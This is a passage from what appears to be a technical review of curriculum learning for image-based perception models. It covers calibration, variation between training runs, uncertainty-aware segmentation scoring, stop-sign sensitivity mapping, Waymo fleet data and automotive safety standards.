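Other recent studies have only half of the needed design. *FOSSIL* (2025) tested a curriculum for diagnosing mpox, a viral disease that causes a rash, on 200 photographs from an independent collection. The network identified 92 of the 100 mpox cases and correctly ruled out mpox in 95 of the 100 others, but the external results cover only the curriculum-trained network, so it is unclear whether standard training would have done as well. *Coarse-to-Fine Curriculum Transfer Learning Using RF-Derived Ultrasound Representations* repeats its breast ultrasound experiments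 with 100 random seeds, which is unusually thorough, but it reports no external results, only scores on the validation images of one small public dataset.

The order of images can also matter after training. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) describes an experiment by Torpey and colleagues in which a program outlines structures in one image after another, using its finished outlines as context for the next. The order of the images changed both the accuracy and the number of corrections needed. Ordering images by uncertainty didn't consistently beat a random order. It did better when it started from the best image, but that advantage depended on choosing the image after seeing the results.

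### Rare findings

The fracture data show that a small test set can establish little about a rare condition. Fracture class A3 had only 16 X-rays, so about three were available for testing. Depending on the curriculum, its F1 score rose by as much as 43% or fell by as much as 46%, and one X-ray could account for much of that change.

Difficulty is easier to study within a common condition. *Curriculum Learning with Synthetic Data for Enhanced Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2025) scored lung nodules on chest X-rays by size, brightness and contrast. The curriculum-trained model detected 93.8% of nodules in the medium group and 83.2% in the hardest. The rate was higher for the medium group than for the easiest, so this hand-made score only partly matches which nodules are difficult for the model. These rates come from cross-validation within the training data.

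*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* now provides a better test of rare findings, with a chest X-ray benchmark that covers some common findings and many rare ones. Its training labels were extracted automatically from radiology reports, so they contain errors, but radiologists labelled the test images by hand. One test set comes from a different institution and was selected for possible rare findings. No published study appears to have used the benchmark to compare easy-first, random and hard-first training order.

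## Predictability, deployed systems and safety assurance

A curriculum could make a perception model safer without making it more accurate, if it made the model's failures easier to predict. For example, the model's confidence might stay reliable in fog, repeated training runs might produce more similar models, or the model might mark the parts of an image that it can't interpret. Few studies test for any of these effects by comparing models trained with and without a curriculum, and most of those that do use small datasets or also change the loss function.

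### Calibration

Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Confidence-Aware Calibration and Scoring Functions for Curriculum Learning*, used 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. Their curriculum ignores the loss on images below a confidence threshold, then lowers the threshold until the loss includes every image. The confidence score comes either from a previously trained network or from how much people agreed on the label.

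With ResNet-34, calibration error was 0.1198 under standard training and 0.0473 under the best curriculum. Most of that improvement came from a different loss. Ordinary training sets the target probability for the right label at 100%. Label smoothing lowers it, for instance to 91% with 1% for each of the nine other classes, which discourages overconfidence. Smoothing alone cut the error to 0.0705, and two refined versions, which adjust the smoothing by model confidence or human agreement, cut it to 0.0557 and 0.0503. With the loss held fixed, the curriculum's effect on calibration error was mixed:

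| Smoothing and network | No curriculum | Ranked by model confidence | Ranked by human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based, ResNet-34 | 0.0557 | 0.0560 | 0.0543 |
| Human-based, ResNet-34 | 0.0503 | 0.0623 | 0.0473 |
| Model-based, DenseNet-121 | 0.0437 | 0.0413 | 0.0556 |
| Human-based, DenseNet-121 | 0.0397 | 0.0521 | 0.0360 |

Calibration error fell in four of the eight comparisons and rose in the other four, although accuracy improved in all eight, by 0.6 to 1.2 points. On a small set of artwork titles, calibration improved in seven of eight comparisons. Ao and colleagues tuned the curriculum's schedule and do not report how much the results varied across repeat runs, so differences this small are hard to interpret. Their test images were ordinary photographs, so they did not test calibration under distribution shift.

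A detector's good calibration in bad weather can be misleading, because its detection performance may still have dropped. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images, without a curriculum, and tested them on ACDC's fog, rain, snow and night scenes. The average precision of the smallest, YOLOv8n, was 57.5% lower at night than on clear images, but its calibration error barely changed, from 0.016 to 0.014.

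Mahin and colleagues take the low error as a sign that the detector's confidence remained reliable. This is right for the boxes it drew, but the calculation leaves out every object without a box. At night, YOLOv8n found only 25% of the people, compared with 45% on the clear images, while the share of its "person" boxes that were correct rose from 69% to 73%. A curriculum study that reported only calibration error could therefore make a detector that misses most pedestrians look trustworthy.

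Calibration got worse for another detector, DETR, from 0.438 on clear images to 0.579 at night. But DETR was a poor detector even in clear weather, with an average precision of 28%, while the other four scored between 56% and 68%. All five used the same learning rate, which may not have suited DETR.

Teams that want well-calibrated confidence can also train for it. *ESD* (2023) tests several penalties for miscalibration, each added to the usual training loss. On corrupted CIFAR images, networks trained with these penalties were better calibrated than networks trained on the usual loss alone. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, divides a network's raw outputs by one number chosen on held-out data. It can become much less effective when conditions change, but once the researchers applied it to all the networks, most of the penalties gave no further benefit. A curriculum meant to improve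 calibration would have to outperform these methods as well as an uncalibrated baseline.

The order of training data seems to affect how confident language models are. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on easy-first, hard-first and shuffled data, and both ordered versions differed from the shuffled one in internal confidence. These measurements do not show how often the model's confidence is justified.

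### Variation between training runs

Two networks can differ even if they have the same design, data and schedule, because training starts from random weights and draws batches at random. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) cites a 1.3% difference in CIFAR-10 accuracy between networks trained with different random seeds. Yet networks that did unusually well on one set of test images did no better than average on a second set, so they happened to suit the first set and were not better overall.

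Predictability depends on which images a network gets wrong as well as how many. If two training runs each produce a detector that misses 10 of 100 pedestrians, the detectors may miss the same 10 or have no misses in common. If they have none in common, a team that retrained its detector would have to find its weaknesses again. Studies nearly always report only the standard deviation of accuracy, which is zero in both cases. There is some reason to expect overlap, because convolutional networks learn images in much the same order from run to run.

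The best evidence that a curriculum can make training on images more consistent comes from Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues' study of fracture X-rays. Over ten runs each, scores varied only about a third as much with the curriculum as without it. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, but standard training may be unusually erratic on such a small dataset.

Li and colleagues report an even larger difference for their driving planner, which works from recorded positions, not images. They measured the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one:

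| Training | Mean error over three seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios weighted equally | 1.772 m | 0.134 m |
| Curriculum using hand-made difficulty scores | 1.822 m | 0.014 m |
| Curriculum using gradient-based scores | 1.704 m | 0.029 m |

The gradient-based score estimates how much training on a scenario would reduce the loss on validation data. Both curricula weight all scenarios equally for three epochs, then gradually give high-scoring scenarios up to three times the weight of the lowest-scoring ones.

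Three runs are very few for estimating a standard deviation. If the results follow a bell curve, the true value could be from about half to six times the measured one. The nearly tenfold gap between the first two rows would still be unusual by chance, but the gap between the first and third is less certain. The most consistent method also had the largest average planning error. Self-paced learning, another curriculum, was less consistent than equal weighting, with a standard deviation of 19.5% of its mean compared with 7.6%. The unequal weights also stay in place until training ends, so they could explain the steadier results even if the gradual schedule contributed nothing.

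Dogan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2019), in *Label-similarity Curriculum Learning*, made the labels harder over time instead of the images. A cheetah's label at first gives some probability to similar animals such as leopards, so the network is penalised only slightly for confusing the two. The label then shifts towards "cheetah" alone. Over four runs per setting on ImageNet, a large photographic dataset, the spread of results between runs was sometimes smaller than under standard training and sometimes larger.

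As with calibration, a more direct method exists. *Learning to be Reproducible* (2026) changes the loss function to reduce the effects of randomness in training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this cut the standard deviation between runs, in some cases by more than 70%, without lowering accuracy.

### Is the model uncertain where it is wrong?

In *Improving the Reliability of Semantic Segmentation of Medical Images by Uncertainty Modeling*, Iwamoto, Raytchev and colleagues (2021) measured how often a network was uncertain about the pixels it got wrong in 59 microscope images of stem-cell colonies. They estimated uncertainty from repeated predictions, as Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues did, and counted a pixel as uncertain if its entropy exceeded a threshold.

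Their curriculum trains the network once, then cuts new training patches from the images, more densely where the network was uncertain. The distance to the next patch is

step = 160 × exp(−H²/0.32) pixels,

where H is the average uncertainty of the current patch, from 0 to 1. The program moves 160 pixels after a patch with no uncertainty, 73 pixels at H = 0.5 and 7 pixels at H = 1. This concentrates training on difficult areas and has no easy-to-hard ranking beyond that.

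The abstract reports a significant gain in reliability, but the curriculum runs also had more training, and most used a different loss in the later stages. The table below gives the share of wrong pixels that the network marked as uncertain. The first stage of every curriculum run used cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Dice is a loss based on the overlap between the predicted and true regions.

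| Loss | One stage | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| Sensitivity-specificity | 35.6% | 32.6% |
| Cross-entropy and Dice | 35.8% | 34.0% |
| Dice | No figure | 43.1% |

The network did better without the curriculum in two of the three rows that allow a comparison. The curriculum helped when the network was trained with cross-entropy, but that run had four stages of ten epochs and the baseline had only one such stage. Iwamoto and colleagues say that starting with Dice gave much worse results, so the 43.1% may depend on training with cross-entropy first and Dice second, with or without the resampling. Even in the run that reached 43.1%, the network was confident about 57% of the pixels it got wrong.

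### Scoring a model that can decline to answer

Parts of a night photograph are too dark for a person to interpret. Most segmentation benchmarks exclude these regions, so a network's labels there do not affect its score. *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2019) introduced the Dark Zurich dataset and a score that includes these regions.

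Annotators first saw only the night image and marked as invalid every region that they couldn't identify with certainty. They then looked at a daytime photograph of the same place and labelled the parts of the invalid regions that it let them identify. They labelled 272 million pixels in 151 images, of which 57 million (21%) were invalid. When two people annotated the same 20 images, they agreed on 93.5% of the labels and 95% of the invalid markings. The journal version by Sakaridis and colleagues brought the total to 201 annotated images.

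A network can now answer "invalid" instead of naming a class. In practice, the tester sets a confidence threshold and treats every prediction below it as "invalid". The score, uncertainty-aware intersection over union (UIoU), is

UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI).

For a class such as pavement, TP (true positives) counts pavement pixels that the network labels correctly, FP (false positives) counts other pixels that it labels as pavement, and FN (false negatives) counts pavement pixels that it labels as something else. TI (true invalids) counts pavement pixels where the network outputs "invalid" and the annotators could not identify them either. FI (false invalids) counts pavement pixels where the network outputs "invalid" but the annotators could identify them. If the network never outputs "invalid", the score equals ordinary intersection over union.

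Suppose a night image shows 200 pixels of well-lit road and 100 pixels of pavement, of which 60 are lit and 40 are in deep shadow. A network labels all the lit pixels correctly. In the shadow it guesses, labelling 10 pixels as pavement and 30 as road. The table compares its score with those of networks that leave some pixels unlabelled.

| Behaviour | Pavement | Road | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses in the shadow | 70/100 = 0.70 | 200/230 = 0.87 | 0.78 |
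| Declines in the shadow | 100/100 = 1.00 | 200/200 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Also declines on 20 lit pavement pixels | 80/100 = 0.80 | 200/200 = 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Declines everywhere | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0/200 = 0.00 | 0.20 |

A network scores higher if it declines to label pixels in the shadow than if it guesses, but its score falls if it declines where a person can see. A benchmark that excluded the shadow would give the networks in the first two rows the same perfect score, even though the first mislabelled 30 pixels of pavement as road.

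On invalid pixels, a network scores as well for declining to give a label as for giving the right one, so declining there never scores worse than labelling. This suits a safety test, but it also means that a network with a high UIoU may not provide enough information to drive by. The labels also miss any pedestrians hidden in the dark, since the daytime photographs can't show them.

Sakaridis and colleagues compared their curriculum-adapted network with an older adapted network and an unadapted daytime one. The curriculum network scored highest at every threshold because it labelled more pixels correctly. But declining to label some pixels raised all three networks' scores by a similar amount, about 3% at each network's best threshold, so there is little sign that the curriculum made the network better at identifying parts of an image too unclear to label. The comparison isn't conclusive,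 because a more accurate network has fewer mistakes left to avoid by declining.

### Mapping where predictions become unstable

An operator also needs to know in advance which conditions are likely to cause trouble. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, presents a method for mapping these conditions. In a simulator, a car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour while five different detectors process the same camera images. At each distance, the program sets any "stop sign" probability below 0.20 to zero, then calculates the mean and standard deviation across the five detectors.

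The system passes if the mean reaches 0.75 before the car is too close to stop comfortably, and stays there. The stopping distance in metres is

s × r/3.6 + s²/(250f),

where s is speed in km/h, r is reaction time in seconds and f is the friction of the road. At 48.3 km/h with a one-second reaction time, it is about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25).

The first experiment combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four levels of obstruction, in 972 scenarios. Fog and low sun had the greatest effect. Predictions varied most when the fog was densest and the sun was 10 degrees below the horizon. A second experiment, with 1,056 scenarios, added harsher weather and altered signs.

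Some failures occurred in good weather. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign on a clear day, the mean probability was close to zero at the stopping distance and didn't pass 0.75 until the car was within 14 metres. With the same obstruction on a rainy night, the mean rose to 0.68 at 16.6 metres, fell to 0.55 three metres later and then recovered. A car that started to brake when the probability rose might have released the brakes when it fell.

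Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road stopping distance of 25.55 metres in every scenario, including the rainy ones. A car on a wet road could need twice that distance by their own formula, so there would be more failures in rain than the test counted.

Disagreement between detectors does not reveal every failure. If three detectors give a sign a probability of 0.9 and two give it zero, the standard deviation is 0.44, but if all five miss the sign, the standard deviation is zero. Nearly the same thing happened with a stop sign whose colour and texture the researchers had altered. At 31.6 metres, the mean probability fell to about 0.15 while the spread narrowed, because the detectors agreed on the wrong answer. A map of unstable conditions therefore has to include the mean as well as the spread.

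The study doesn't compare training methods, but its design would suit a test of curricula. A researcher could replace the five detectors with several runs of one detector, trained easy-first, in random-curriculum order and by standard training, and draw a map for each. If the easy-first detectors failed in a smaller or more regular set of conditions, an operator could use this to decide when to keep the car off the road, a benefit that average accuracy would not show.

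### What fleet records can show

Jiang and colleagues at Waymo scored driving data by difficulty, but they used the scores to choose which objects to pay people to label, not to order a detector's training. Outsiders can't tell from a research paper how a company trains the models in its cars, and they can't infer the training order from how a finished car drives.

As Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. This result depends on the whole service, including its sensors, maps, planning software and choice of routes as well as its perception models. The order in which those models were trained is a small part of that. To measure its effect, Waymo would have to run two fleets that differed only in training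 order.

Even then, if one fleet had one injury crash per million miles and a better training order prevented a tenth of such crashes, each fleet would need to drive about 1.5 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than five times the distance in Waymo's analysis. The company would also have to leave the rest of its software unchanged in the meantime.

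The failures are no easier to trace. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A car might enter a closure because its cameras missed the cones, because its map was out of date, or because it detected everything and planned badly. Only the first could come from perception training, and a lack of similar scenes in the training data would explain it as well as a poor training order would. The incidents also barely affect the injury statistics, so a fleet can have an excellent average injury record and still handle a rare situation badly.

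Replaying the same recorded drives through two perception models that differ only in training order would isolate the effect of that order far better, and would cost much less.

### What safety standards require

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are among the documents most relevant to whether a developer could cite a curriculum as evidence of safety. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as when a working camera system fails to recognize a pedestrian against low sun. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk from the ones they know about, and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI system, the quality and coverage of its data, testing, and monitoring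 after release, and requires a reasoned argument from these that the system is safe enough.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case, a structured set of claims with arguments and evidence for each. It doesn't prescribe a training method or set a pass mark for accuracy. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers the training process in the most detail. Applicants document their data, learning algorithm and training settings, and verify the finished model on separate test data. They also analyse how stable the learning process is when, for example, the random starting weights or the training data change slightly.

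None of the four treats easy-first training as a sign of safety. A developer would record the order as part of the training process, so that an assessor could understand and repeat it. The developer could also make a narrow claim about that process, but the evidence would have to be the results of training runs, not the schedule itself. For example, if 20 easy-first runs produced much more consistent detectors than 20 standard runs, those results would be relevant to the stability analysis in the aviation guidance.

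Claims about a detector's behaviour on the road require tests of the finished model. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians in light fog, a developer would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. This number is the same whether the training examples were ordered from easy to hard or at random. If the developer later changes the order and retrains the detector, its weights change, and the old test results no longer apply to the new model.

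A curriculum can give an assessor more to check. If the training schedule never reached the hardest images, the developer would need to list the omitted cases and test the model on them separately.
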